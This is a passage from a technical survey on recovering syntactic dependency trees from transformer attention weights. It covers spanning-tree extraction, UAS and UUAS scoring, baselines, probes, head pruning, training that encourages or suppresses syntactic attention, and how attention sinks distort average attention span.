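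Adding the weights is also a choice. A parser that assigns probabilities to links typically looks for the tree with the largest product, and *Please Mind the Root* (2020) notes that the same algorithm can find that tree by adding the logarithms of the probabilities. In a sum, one strong link can make up for a very weak one. Links of 0.9 and 0.1 have a larger sum than two links of 0.45 (1.0 against 0.9) but a smaller product (0.09 against 0.20). In the example, both rules choose the same tree.

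The most important assumption is that there is a tree to find. The algorithm returns one whatever the weights are. Even if the weights were all equal or random, the output would still connect every word without a loop and look like a grammatical analysis when drawn. The tree's shape is therefore no evidence that the model represents grammar. Any evidence has to come from how well the links match the treebank, compared with trees made without a trained model, because even random trees get some links right. With "reads" as the root, this sentence has 16 possible trees, and one picked at random would have half of its links right on average, ignoring their direction. In general, a random tree links any two words with probability 2/*n*, so for a sentence of 20 words the figure is one in ten.

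### Where the root comes from

Parsers usually add an artificial root symbol to the sentence and learn which word to attach to it. Attention weights have no such symbol, so Raganato and Tiedemann took the correct root from the treebank. Htut and colleagues did the same, and Limisiewicz and colleagues forced the correct root by setting its row in the final matrix to zero.

Taking the root from the treebank can change the result considerably. Without a given root, one could run the algorithm once with each word as the root and keep the tree with the highest total. In the example, that tree would have "books" as its root and a total of 1.72, because "reads" gives "books" slightly more attention than it gets back. The attention weights alone would therefore make the object the root of the sentence.

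When the scores are symmetric, as in Ravishankar and colleagues' work, the choice of root affects only the direction of the links, not which words the algorithm connects.

Supplying a word as the root avoids a problem parsers have with their root symbol. A dependency tree should have exactly one word attached to the symbol, but an ordinary maximum spanning tree can have several. *Please Mind the Root* examined a leading parser on 63 treebanks and found this error in 1.8% of its trees on average, and in 24% for Kurmanji, which had only 20 training sentences.

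### UAS and UUAS

The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the percentage of words attached to the correct syntactic head, counting the root as correct if it is the right word. The undirected version (UUAS) is the percentage of links that are correct when direction is ignored. The two scores can differ widely for the same tree. In the tree with "books" as its root, "She" and "old" have the right heads, but "reads" and "books" don't, so the UAS is 50%. All three links join the right pairs of words, so the UUAS is 100%.

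There are good reasons to ignore direction when scoring a tree. Klein and Manning (2004), in *Corpus-Based Induction of Syntactic Structure*, point out that linguists disagree about the direction of some dependencies. In "She may read", for instance, either verb could be the syntactic head of the other. A method that consistently makes the opposite choice to the treebank's would lose points under UAS even though it connected the right words.

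Ignoring the direction of links makes UUAS a more lenient measure. On English sentences of up to 10 words, Klein and Manning's random trees scored 30.1% with direction and 45.6% without it. Linking each word to the next scored 33.6% and 56.7%. A UUAS therefore often looks impressive until one compares it with the scores of simple rules on the same sentences.

Linking each word in "She reads old books" to the next pairs "She" with "reads", "reads" with "old", and "old" with "books". The first and last of these three links are correct, so this method gets a UUAS of 67% without a model or any knowledge of English.

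### Baselines

The score of this method, the adjacent-word baseline, depends heavily on the language and the annotation. Ravishankar and colleagues, using Universal Dependencies, report 36% for English and German but 55% for Korean. Klein and Manning got 53.2% for English on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, annotated in a different style. So a UUAS of 50% for English could be well above the baseline or slightly below it, depending on the treebank.

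A branching baseline also links neighbours, but always in the same direction. In the example, attaching each word to the one on its right gets "She" and "old" correct, while attaching each word to the one on its left gets none correct. Researchers use the names inconsistently. Clark and colleagues call the baseline right-branching when the syntactic head is always on the right, while Klein and Manning use the term when the head is on the left. The two baselines score the same under UUAS, but their scores can differ widely under UAS. Raganato and Tiedemann's right-branching and left-branching baselines scored 35.1% and 10.4% on the same English sentences.

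Positional baselines are stronger because they use the best fixed distance for each type of link. In the data of Clark and colleagues, the word to the right of an adjective is its syntactic head 68.3% of the time, and the word to the right of a subject is its head 45.5% of the time. For a direct object, the best guess is the word two places to its left, which is correct 40.0% of the time. These three rules recover the entire tree of "She reads old books". However, applying them requires the treebank's labels for the subject, object and adjective, so they suit tests of one type of link at a time.

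For a random baseline, one can replace the attention weights with random numbers, as Raganato and Tiedemann did, or run an untrained model, as Htut and colleagues did. The untrained model is the more informative comparison because it has the same architecture and receives the same words in the same order, so any advantage of the trained model must come from training. But a trained head that always attends to the next word would also beat this baseline, without representing any grammar.

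How the root is handled can bias these comparisons. In a 20-word sentence, giving the algorithm the correct root earns it 5 points of UAS before it uses any attention weights. Raganato and Tiedemann also gave the correct root to their branching and random baselines. Htut and colleagues gave it to their models but not to their right-branching baseline, and they acknowledge that this may have raised the models' results slightly. They scored the trees by UUAS, which gives no credit for the root itself, but knowing the root still ruled out some wrong trees.

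### Taking the largest weight

A simpler approach skips the search and links each word to the one that gets its largest weight. In the example, this links "She" and "reads" to each other, and "old" and "books" to each other. The result is two separate pairs, with no link between the verb and its object.

Clark and colleagues used this rule to look for attention heads that specialise in one type of link. To test a head on direct objects, they took every word that the treebank marks as a direct object and checked whether its largest weight went to the right verb. The head's behaviour at other words doesn't affect the score. The rule therefore doesn't require a head to contain a whole tree, but it does need a treebank to identify which words to score. Htut and colleagues used both methods, the largest weight to find specialised heads and the spanning tree to find heads that might parse whole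 sentences.

The rule is still in use. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) applies it to GPT-2-style models, using the larger of the two weights between each pair of words. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* also calculates a UAS from the rule, by finding the best attention head for each type of link and averaging their scores. This UAS isn't comparable with that of an extracted tree, because choosing which head to use requires knowing each word's grammatical relation, and the chosen links may not form a tree.

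### Extracting phrases

Linguists also describe sentences as phrases within phrases. In "She reads old books", "old books" is a phrase inside the larger phrase "reads old books". Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, extracted such structures from translation models. They had noticed that in about two thirds of the attention heads, several positions in a row often attend to the same position, and these runs often coincide with phrases.

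Their method keeps only the largest weight at each position and treats every run as a candidate phrase. If "old" and "books" both attend to "books" in one head, "old books" is a candidate. If "reads", "old" and "books" all attend to the full stop in another, so is "reads old books". A candidate's weight is the average attention within the run, added up over all heads that contain it, and adjusted so that short phrases don't dominate merely because they are more common. An algorithm then looks for the best way to divide the sentence in two, divide each part in two, and so on. If a stretch of text is split into a left part *L* and a right part *R*, its score is:

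$$\text{score}=\max_{\text{splits}}\ \tfrac{1}{4}\big[s(L)+w(L)+s(R)+w(R)\big]$$

Here *w* is the weight of a part as a candidate phrase, and *s* is the score of the best structure inside it.

Like the spanning tree, Mareček and Rosa's method returns a complete structure for any weights. To evaluate a structure, they counted how many of its phrases were compatible with a standard parser's phrases, and vice versa. Two phrases are incompatible if they overlap without either containing the other, as "She reads" and "reads old books" do. Their baselines were untrained models and structures that divide the sentence as evenly as possible. They note that the parser's English trees branch strongly to the right, so a purely right-branching structure would probably have been a tougher baseline for English, but they don't report one.

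Mareček and Rosa deliberately used all the heads, because selecting those that look grammatical brings the researcher's expectations into the result. When they selected heads using the parser's output, agreement with the parser improved, but they suspected the gains were inflated. *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads* (2020) describes how to rank and combine heads without annotated sentences.

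### Training a probe on the weights

At the other extreme, Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict syntactic heads from BERT's attention weights. It estimates the probability that word *i* is the syntactic head of word *j*:

$$p(i\mid j)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144}w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij}+u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\Big)$$

The sum runs over all 144 attention heads, and the probe learns two numbers for each head, one for each direction of attention. It learns them from the treebank, so nobody has to choose heads or directions by hand. In a second version, the numbers also depend on the two words involved. For "the" and "cat", the probe can then rely mainly on a head that is good at linking articles to nouns.

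However, training on the treebank can teach a probe grammar that the attention weights don't contain, which is why Mareček and Rosa avoided training. A probe therefore needs baselines that get the same training. A small network that received the words and their distances, but no attention weights, reached a UAS of 58%, compared with 26% for the right-branching baseline. The second version of the probe reached 77%, which should be judged against the 58%. Even the 19-point difference shows only that a trained classifier can combine information spread across the weights, not whether any part of BERT combines it in the same way.

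Some recent studies also report trees, or a UUAS, without using attention weights. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trains a probe on the vectors in the residual stream, so that the distance between two words' vectors matches the number of links between them in the treebank. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) builds maximum spanning trees from the similarity of these vectors, with no training. The residual stream also contains the feedforward networks' output, so a good tree from either method wouldn't show that the attention weights contain one.

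## Do the extracted trees show that a model uses syntax?

Trees extracted from single attention heads are barely more accurate than trees that attach every word to its right-hand neighbour. Yet some heads pick out one grammatical relation, such as the link between a verb and its object, far more accurately than any rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. These scores measure how well the weights match a linguist's analysis. To test whether models rely on that match, researchers have removed heads, trained models to attend along grammatical links, and trained others to avoid doing so.

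### Whole trees

Raganato and Tiedemann built trees from each of the 48 encoder heads in each of seven translation models, 336 heads in all. The table compares the best head's UAS (the percentage of words attached correctly) with the scores of the baselines and of a parser trained on annotated sentences.

| Method | UAS |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10.1 |
| Left-branching | 10.4 |
| Right-branching | 35.1 |
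| Best of 336 heads | 38.9 |
| Trained parser | 88.2 |

The best head came from the model that translates into Chinese. In the models for Czech, German, Estonian, Finnish and Russian, the best head scored within about one point of the right-branching baseline. In the Turkish model, which had by far the least training data, it scored three points below the baseline. Raganato and Tiedemann noticed that their higher-scoring trees linked each word to the next one. Heads that produce such trees score about 35% because they behave like the baseline, so the score is little evidence of grammar.

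BERT's attention heads do only slightly better than the right-branching baseline. Clark and colleagues found that the best one in the smaller BERT gave its largest weight to the correct syntactic head for 34.5% of words, against 26.3% for right-branching on the same sentences. Htut and colleagues tested the larger BERT, which has 384 heads, and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained longer. The models' trees were usually a little better than the baseline's, but only the models were given the correct root. Htut and colleagues concluded that these models have specialist heads for particular relations but no generalist head that parses whole sentences significantly better than a trivial baseline.

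Combining heads works much better than using a single head. On the sentences that Raganato and Tiedemann used, Limisiewicz and colleagues got 52.0% by combining 48 heads in the smaller BERT, compared with 37.2% for its best single head and 35.5% for right-branching. They needed annotated sentences to choose the heads, but the choice consists of at most 96 head numbers, which is too little information to teach the method much grammar. When they chose the heads using only 20 sentences, the trees still scored 43.6%. This is good evidence that BERT's attention weights carry grammatical information beyond word order, even though the 48-head trees attach almost half the words wrongly.

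Much of the improvement seems to come from averaging heads, not from choosing separate heads for each type of link. When Limisiewicz and colleagues used the same heads for every type, they needed only eight heads and scored 51.2%. The full method also names the type of each link, but it got both the link and its type right for only 21.7% of words.

The method also failed in some languages. With multilingual BERT, which Google trained on text in 104 languages, the trees scored 29.3% for Turkish, while the better of the two branching baselines scored 38.8%. For Korean, the scores were 28.8% and 49.3%.

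### Specialist heads

The best heads for single relations are more impressive. The table shows how often the best head in each model linked a word to the correct partner, and how often picking the word at the best fixed distance for that relation would have been correct. The figures for the smaller BERT come from Clark and colleagues, and the figures for the larger one come from Htut and colleagues, who used a different treebank.

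| Relation | Fixed distance | Smaller BERT | Fixed distance | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 40.0 | 86.8 | 40.5 | 86.4 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 51.7 | 94.3 | 56.7 | 96.3 |
| Subject | 45.5 | 58.5 | 40.4 | 60.7 |
| Adjective | 68.3 | 75.6 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| Adverb | 40.2 | 48.8 | 57.6 | 62.6 |

Picking the best of several hundred heads always inflates the score, but it can't explain a score of 86% for direct objects. The best head in an untrained copy of BERT, which has just as many heads, scored 12.9%. A head that attends to a fixed position would also miss most direct objects, because they can be one, two or five words from their verbs.

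The advantage is much smaller for many other relations. For nouns that modify other nouns, as in "stock market", the best head in the smaller BERT scored 70.4%, while the fixed-distance baseline scored 70.2%. Clark and colleagues therefore don't claim that individual heads capture dependency structure as a whole.

Some heads also specialize in more than one relation. In the smaller BERT, one head in the fourth layer had the best score for adjectives, for nouns that modify nouns, and for two kinds of auxiliary verb. Limisiewicz and colleagues found similar overlaps in multilingual BERT, where some heads link adjectives, determiners and auxiliaries to the main word of their phrase. Linguists' labels may therefore be too narrow to describe what a head does. "Attends to the main word of the phrase" describes such a head better than "finds the noun that an adjective modifies".

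Mismatches can also come from the annotation. In "the dog's tail", the treebank that Clark and colleagues used marks "dog" as the dependent in the possessive link, while one of BERT's heads treats "'s" as the dependent. Limisiewicz and colleagues changed the annotation of a few constructions to suit BERT, such as making "is" the root of "a cat is an animal". This raised their best accuracy for subjects from 70.1% to 76.0%. Changing the annotation to fit the model makes a high score less informative, but the original scheme was only one of several that linguists accept.

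A better language model does not necessarily have better specialist heads. RoBERTa outperforms BERT on many language tasks, but its best head for direct objects scored 69.3%, against 77.4% for the larger BERT model that, like RoBERTa, distinguishes capital letters. When Htut and colleagues used the spanning-tree method instead, RoBERTa did best on all four relations they examined. The accuracy of a model's heads is therefore a poor measure of how much grammar the model has learned.

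If BERT used its specialist heads to judge grammar, training it to judge grammar might make them more accurate. Htut and colleagues found that the heads hardly changed in a copy of BERT trained to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. In a copy trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the heads got slightly worse at most relations and better at those between clauses. For clauses that act as subjects, as in "what she said surprised me", the best score rose from 48.1% to 63.0%. But all the published percentages for this relation are consistent with a sample of 27 clauses, so the improvement may amount to four sentences.

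### Training a model to parse

Most of these scores are for English, where word order is fairly rigid. Ravishankar and colleagues extracted trees from multilingual BERT in 18 languages, using translations of the same 1,000 sentences. They then trained the model as part of a parser and extracted the trees again. They reasoned that if attention still failed to show the trees after this training, the model must be storing syntax in some other way.

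To find out which parts of the model could produce tree-like attention, they repeated the training while freezing most of BERT's parameters. One version updated only the matrices that produce the keys, another only those that produce the queries, and so on. The parser's own layers, which sit on top of BERT, were trained in every version. The table gives the percentage of links that the best head in each version got right, ignoring direction (UUAS).

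| Version | English | Czech | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent words, no model | 36 | 40 | 40 | 43 |
| Before parser training | 47 | 53 | 41 | 45 |
| Only keys trained | 53 | 64 | 41 | 44 |
| Only queries trained | 66 | 74 | 42 | 45 |
| Keys and queries trained | 65 | 76 | 43 | 44 |
| Only values trained | 64 | 72 | 45 | 45 |
| Only dense layers trained | 60 | 71 | 42 | 44 |
| All parameters trained | 71 | 78 | 45 | 42 |

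Before parser training, the best head beat the adjacent-word baseline in all 18 languages, but by only one point in French, Italian and Chinese. A gap that small could easily come from choosing the best of 144 heads on the test sentences. Ravishankar and colleagues suspect that the low scores for Chinese and Japanese are related to how BERT splits their characters into tokens. They could not explain the low French and Italian scores.

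Training on parsing raised the scores greatly in most languages. But Ravishankar and colleagues trained the model on the correct trees for the same sentences they later extracted trees from, so the 71% for English doesn't show how well attention would match the trees of new sentences. This overlap also makes the low scores more surprising. The best head reached only 45% in French and fell below the baseline in Japanese and Chinese.

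In English, training only the values did about as well as training the keys and queries, even though the keys and queries determine the attention weights. New values in one layer change the residual stream, so the frozen queries and keys of every later layer produce different weights. With only the values trained, the best English head was in the last layer. That layer's own values cannot affect its weights, so the improvement must have come from what earlier layers wrote into the residual stream.

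Ravishankar and colleagues reverse the usual description of keys and queries, saying that keys represent the tokens that attend and queries represent the tokens they attend to. Normally, when "old" attends to "books", the query comes from "old" and the key from "books". The paper uses the standard symbol for the query matrices, so the labels in its results probably have the usual meaning and only the description is reversed. If so, the score of 66% for English comes from changing the attending word's query.

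They also tested the finished parsers on new sentences from other treebanks. The parsers attached words about equally well whichever part of BERT they had trained, even though the scores of the best attention trees for English ranged from 53% to 71%. Parsing, unlike most tasks, requires computing syntax. So a model can compute a sentence's syntax accurately even if no single head's weights look much like the tree.

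### Removing heads

Clark and colleagues said they wanted to know what information BERT had learned, and that a head could be worth studying even if the model didn't always use it. Removing a head tests whether the model uses it.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed heads from models that translate English into Russian. They first classified the encoder's important heads by what they attend to:

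- Positional heads give their largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads find a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than the best fixed distance.
- One head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence.

In the model trained on news and similar text, the best head for linking verbs to their objects was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the fixed-distance baseline.

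To remove heads, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$ and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda\sum_{i} P(g_i\neq 0)$$

A larger λ closes more gates. Each gate ended up almost fully open or fully closed, so the result was an ordinary transformer with fewer heads. The encoder could adapt as it lost heads, but the decoder, which writes the translation, stayed fixed so that it couldn't take over the lost heads' functions.

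With only 10 of its 48 encoder heads left, the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, was within 0.15 points of the original. A model for film subtitles lost only 0.25 points with four heads left. The specialised heads were generally removed last, and a model with 17 heads still had every function that Voita and colleagues had identified.

They conclude that the specialised heads are the most important for translation. That is reasonable for specialised heads in general, but it's weaker evidence about syntax, because the surviving heads also included some that merely attend to the next or previous word. BLEU scores a translation as a whole, so it can't show which errors would result from removing only the syntactic heads.

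As the number of heads fell, some functions moved to other heads. Positional heads, for example, began to track grammatical relations as well. This makes it harder to say that any particular head was necessary, but it may be better evidence that the function was. If the syntactic heads had been useless, nothing in training would have favoured rebuilding their behaviour elsewhere.

A model may also need some heads to learn, even if it can do without them once trained. When Voita and colleagues removed heads throughout the model, leaving 26 of 144, BLEU fell from 29.6 to 28.90. A model trained from the start with the same 26 heads reached only 28.41.

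*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation for why models have both specialised heads and heads that researchers can safely remove. It argues that dividing the entries of the keys among several heads reduces interference between the relations that a layer has to track. According to its analysis, performance depends mainly on the total number of entries, as long as no head has too few.

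*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reports a pruning experiment on a highly simplified attention model. With *H* heads and *F* hidden features to detect, about *H* − *F* heads could be removed without a significant loss, so a model with eight heads and three features could lose about five. Specialisation was clearest when the softmax let a head's weights sum to less than 1. With the ordinary softmax, heads with nothing relevant to attend to made the attention maps noisy. Neither study shows that the features in a real language model are grammatical relations.

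### Encouraging and suppressing syntactic attention

Another test of whether syntactic attention is useful is to add more of it. In *Promoting the Knowledge of Source Syntax in Transformer NMT Is Not Needed*, Pham, Macháček and Bojar (2019) trained a Czech-to-English translation model with a second objective that taught one encoder head to attend from each word to its syntactic head, as identified by an automatic parser.

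Translation improved by more than one BLEU point, which would normally be evidence that syntax helps. But Pham and colleagues also trained a model in which the head always had to attend to the previous word. They call this pattern a linear tree because it links the words in a chain, with no grammatical analysis.

| Target of the trained head | Layer | BLEU | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | – | 36.66 | – |
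| Syntactic head | First | 36.60 | 82.85 |
| Syntactic head | Second | 38.01 | 90.78 |
| Previous word | First | 38.14 | 99.96 |
| Previous word | Second | 38.06 | 99.99 |

The linear trees helped as much as the real ones, so the gain must come from something the two have in common or from two different effects of the same size. Pham and colleagues suggest that the linear trees may give the model clearer information about word order, or that both kinds of training regularise the attention weights. In models with a trained head, the other heads in the same layer also became more sharply focused, although the training objective did not require it.

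This doesn't show that translation can do without syntax. The ordinary model may already have learned all the syntax it could use, so real trees would add nothing. But without the linear trees, the experiment would have looked like strong evidence that adding source syntax helps. Pham and colleagues write that they were happy to have included the comparison "rather than confidently claiming that source syntax helps Transformer".

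*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Angelica Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether BERT models need syntactic attention to learn grammar. In ordinary training, heads that specialise in grammatical relations appear abruptly, together with a steep fall in prediction error. The models then get better at choosing the grammatical sentence from pairs that differ in one detail. When the researchers penalised attention between grammatically linked words throughout training, this ability did not develop properly. They conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for it.

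Of all the experiments on BERT-era models, this one comes closest to showing that the specialist heads matter for grammar, because it changes the attention and then measures grammatical ability directly. But the penalty affects everything a model might pass between two related words, including information about meaning. If "reads" can't attend to "books", the model loses more than the fact that "books" is the object of "reads".

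The same study found that briefly suppressing syntactic attention early in training, then allowing it, produced a better model than ordinary training did. The researchers think that syntactic attention competes with other useful strategies, and that models settle on it early because it is simple. A finished model may therefore use specialist heads partly because it learned them first. This fits the translation results, where pushing a model further towards syntactic attention had no special benefit.

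### Solving a grammatical task with uninformative attention

It is hard to prove what attention a natural-language task requires, because nobody has a complete description of the task. Artificial languages avoid this problem. In the bracket language that Wen and colleagues studied, every opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type, and pairs can be nested, as phrases are. After "( [ ]", the next bracket may close the round pair or open a new pair, but it can't be a closing square bracket.

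A model can solve the task with a head that attends to the most recent bracket that is still open, in which case the attention map shows which bracket the model used. Wen and colleagues proved that a model can also succeed without such a head. Inserting a complete pair such as "[ ]" never changes which brackets may come next, so the model only needs to make the contributions of the two matching brackets cancel. Many different attention patterns allow this.

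A simple example shows how even equal weights can work. Suppose the first layer has already computed each bracket's type and depth, so that "(" is round at depth 1, while "[" and "]" are square at depth 2. In the next layer, each opening bracket has a value vector $e$ that depends on its type and depth, and a closing bracket has the negative of its partner's. A head that gives all three brackets a weight of one third outputs:

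$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,e(\text{round},1)+\tfrac{1}{3}\,e(\text{square},2)-\tfrac{1}{3}\,e(\text{square},2)=\tfrac{1}{3}\,e(\text{round},1)$$

Only the unclosed round bracket is left, so the rest of the model can identify it exactly. The attention map shows three equal lines, with no sign that one bracket matters more than the others. All the information about nesting is in the value vectors, which the map does not include.

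Standard training also produces such solutions. When Wen and colleagues trained transformers on the bracket language, the models learned widely different attention patterns, even under tight restrictions on the architecture. A tree extracted from a successful model could therefore score no better than chance.

The models were small and the language was artificial, so these results don't show that BERT or any large language model handles grammar this way. They do show that a model can learn the structure even if its attention map is uninformative, so the low scores of single heads in whole-tree tests can't show that a model lacks syntax.

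### Syntax in the residual stream

If a model's grammatical information isn't all in its attention weights, the vectors in the residual stream are an obvious place to look. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, trained a linear map *B* to make distances between BERT's vectors match distances in the dependency tree:

$$d(i,j)\approx\left\|B(h_i-h_j)\right\|^2$$

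Here $d(i,j)$ is the number of links between words *i* and *j* in the tree, and $h_i$ and $h_j$ are their vectors in one layer. In "She reads old books", "She" is one link from "reads" and three links from "old". The recovered tree is the one that connects all the words with the smallest total estimated distance.

Clark and colleagues compared this with the probe they had trained on all 144 heads. The table gives the scores, including two that help interpret theirs.

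| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Probe on BERT's vectors (Hewitt and Manning) | 80 (UUAS) |
| Probe on attention weights and words | 77 (UAS) |
| Probe on attention weights only | 61 (UAS) |
| Words and distances, no attention weights | 58 (UAS) |
| Probe on words and the attention weights of an untrained BERT | 30 (UAS) |
| Right-branching | 26 (UAS) |

Clark and colleagues took the similarity of the first two scores as a sign that BERT's vectors don't contain much more syntactic information than its attention weights. The comparison is too loose to support this, as they partly acknowledge. Only one of the scores accounts for the direction of links, and one probe uses a single layer while the other uses all twelve. Also, without information about the words themselves, the attention probe scores only three points higher than the network with no access to BERT.

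The untrained BERT is a weaker baseline than it might appear, because the probe uses the words only to decide how much weight to give each head. Its score of 30% shows that a probe can't learn to parse from words used this way when the attention weights are meaningless. The network that scored 58% uses the words directly, so it is the fairer comparison.

A probe on the residual stream, like one on attention weights, can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. But the two results together show that BERT encodes more syntax than the poor trees from single heads reveal. Htut and colleagues likewise wrote in 2019 that analysing attention weights directly may miss much of BERT's syntactic knowledge.

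### Left-to-right language models

BERT's scores for individual relations don't carry over directly to the left-to-right models that have since replaced it. In BERT's best head for determiners, "the" attends to the noun that follows. Words in a left-to-right model can't attend to later words, so only the noun can attend to "the".

Specialised heads do seem to form in such models. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, the 2025 study of GPT-2 and the Pythia models, found that these heads emerge rapidly during training, as they do in BERT. It links this change to the point after which further training no longer improves the models' predictions of how people read, and can make them worse. The study tested small and medium-sized models from 2019 to 2023, so its results may not hold for the largest current ones.

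Work on newer models has also extracted trees from the residual stream. Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026), in *StructLens*, build a maximum spanning tree in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their method resembles the one researchers applied to attention weights, but it doesn't use attention weights at all. The score of a link depends on the distance between two tokens' vectors in the residual stream:

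$$W_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\left\|h_i-h_j\right\|}$$

Each token may attach only to an earlier one. This rules out loops, so the best tree links every token after the first to the earlier token with the most similar vector.

Sakajo and colleagues looked for the models' own structure without assuming that a linguist's tree was correct. They measured the share of connected four-token groups in a tree whose tokens were also next to each other in the text. This share rose from the early layers to the middle ones and then fell, and it was lower when they shuffled the tokens. In training checkpoints of another model, OLMo 2 7B, small groups of neighbouring tokens became detectable earlier than large ones.

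These results show that the vectors of nearby tokens become organised in a way that depends on natural word order. They are not evidence of grammatical trees, because a chain linking each token to the previous one would get the highest possible score on this measure. Such a chain is a baseline that a grammatical tree has to beat.

The method can't produce the correct tree even for "She reads old books". The correct tree links "books" to two earlier words, "reads" and "old", but the method allows only one such link. "Old" must then attach to "She" or "reads", and both links are wrong. The method can therefore get at most two of the three links right, and linking each word to the next also gets two right.

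Sakajo and colleagues also used their trees to decide which layers to remove from a model, choosing those whose trees differed least from the previous layer's. With four layers removed from the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, the average score on six tasks was 50.1, compared with 45.7 when they chose layers by comparing the vectors directly and 53.8 for the complete model. With Qwen 2.5 7B, choosing layers by their trees gave 43.7 and the direct comparison gave 45.3. The experiment tests whether the trees identify layers that a model can spare, but it can't show whether either model depends on the links in the trees, because it removes whole layers, including their feedforward networks.

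## What does the average attention span measure?

The average attention span is the mean distance between a position and the positions it attends to, with each distance weighted by attention. It reduces a head's whole pattern to a number of tokens, which makes it tempting to treat that number as the amount of context the head needs. For one head and a text of *N* tokens, it is:

$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,|i-j|$$

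When the head in the earlier example processes "cats" in "dogs chase cats", it gives 0.67 of its attention to "dogs", 0.24 to "chase" and 0.09 to "cats" itself. Its span at "cats" is therefore 0.67 × 2 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 = 1.58 tokens. The head's average span is the mean of its spans at all positions.

### Variants of the formula

Researchers apply the formula to different parts of a model and a text. In *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models*, Jeon and Ham (2026) calculate the average span for each head in models that start with hidden tokens and fill them in over several steps, also averaging over those steps. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) counts only the positions in a model's response, then sorts the heads by span, for example treating the lowest 30% as local and the highest 30% as global.

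*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead calculates a span for each position, using the average weights of the local heads. This shows where in a piece of reasoning these heads attend further back. The span tends to jump at the start of a new chunk of text and fall again within it.

Averaging over a layer or a whole model can hide the few heads that have long spans. If 99 heads have a span of 20 tokens and one has a span of 5,000, the average is about 70 tokens, which is not typical of any of the heads.

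A head's average span can also depend on the length of the text. In a left-to-right model, a head that spreads its attention evenly has an average span of about a quarter of the text, or 25 tokens in a text of 100 and 500 in a text of 2,000. Dividing by the length gives 0.25 in both cases. But a head that always attends to the previous token has a span of 1 in any text, and dividing by the length gives 0.01 for the shorter text and 0.0005 for the longer one. Neither the raw span nor the divided span is comparable across lengths for every kind of head.

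### What a sink does to the average

Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token, 1,000 positions back, and 0.4 to the previous token. Its span at that position is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 1 = 600.4, although it gives no attention to anything 600 tokens back. If the first token is a sink with a value vector close to zero, nearly all of the head's output comes from the previous token. Leaving out the sink gives a span of 1. Including it, the span would rise to 1,200.4 if the first token were 2,000 positions back, even though the head was doing the same thing.

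Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured spans in GPT-2 small on sentences from Wikipedia. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token, and in some heads the figure was over 97%. They called this "null attention" and left it out. The remaining weights no longer sum to 1, so they divided by the total that was left:

$$D=\frac{\sum_i\sum_{j>1}\alpha_{ij}\,(i-j)}{\sum_i\sum_{j>1}\alpha_{ij}}$$

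Vig and Belinkov's formula gives a different result from rescaling the weights at each position and then averaging. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to a token 20 back at one position, and all its attention to the previous token at another. Their formula gives (0.1 × 20 + 1 × 1) / 1.1, or about 2.7. Rescaling each position first gives (20 + 1) / 2 = 10.5. Their version seems better for most purposes, because a position where the head is almost inactive has little influence on the result. But if a head gives 97% of its attention to the first token, both numbers describe only the remaining 3%.

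*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* reduces the sink's effect by capping each distance at a small maximum. With a cap of 10 tokens, the span in the first example falls from 600.4 to 6.4, though the sink still raises the average. The formula in *Sparse Junction Steering* neither caps distances nor excludes the sink, so a head that attends mostly to the first token would rank as global. The paper interprets a large span as a sign of frequent long-range dependencies, which would be wrong for such a head.

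Vig and Belinkov excluded the first token and found the longest attention spans in GPT-2's deepest layers, although heads in the same layer differed widely. They concluded that these layers capture longer-distance relationships. The sentences they analyzed averaged only 27.7 tokens, so a long distance here is about a dozen tokens.

They also found that heads with shorter spans put more of their attention on grammatically linked words (correlation −0.73). This is mostly what one would expect from distance alone, since adjacent tokens in their data had a 42% chance of being grammatically linked, compared with 2% for tokens ten apart. The head whose attention best matched grammatical links simply attended to the previous token.

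### Different patterns with the same average

Even without sinks, very different heads can have the same average span. The table shows three invented patterns at one position.

| Pattern | Mean distance | Median distance | Entropy | Attention within 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the token 100 back | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9 on the previous token, 0.1 on the token 991 back | 100 | 1 | 0.33 | 90% |
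| Even over the previous 199 tokens | 100 | 100 | 5.29 | 32% |

The median is the distance within which half of the attention falls. It shows that the second head is mostly local, but it doesn't distinguish the first head from the third. It is also resistant to sinks only while they get less than half of the attention. In the example with 0.6 on the first token, the median is 1,000, which is even more misleading than the mean.

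Entropy measures how widely a position spreads its attention:

$$H_i=-\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij}$$

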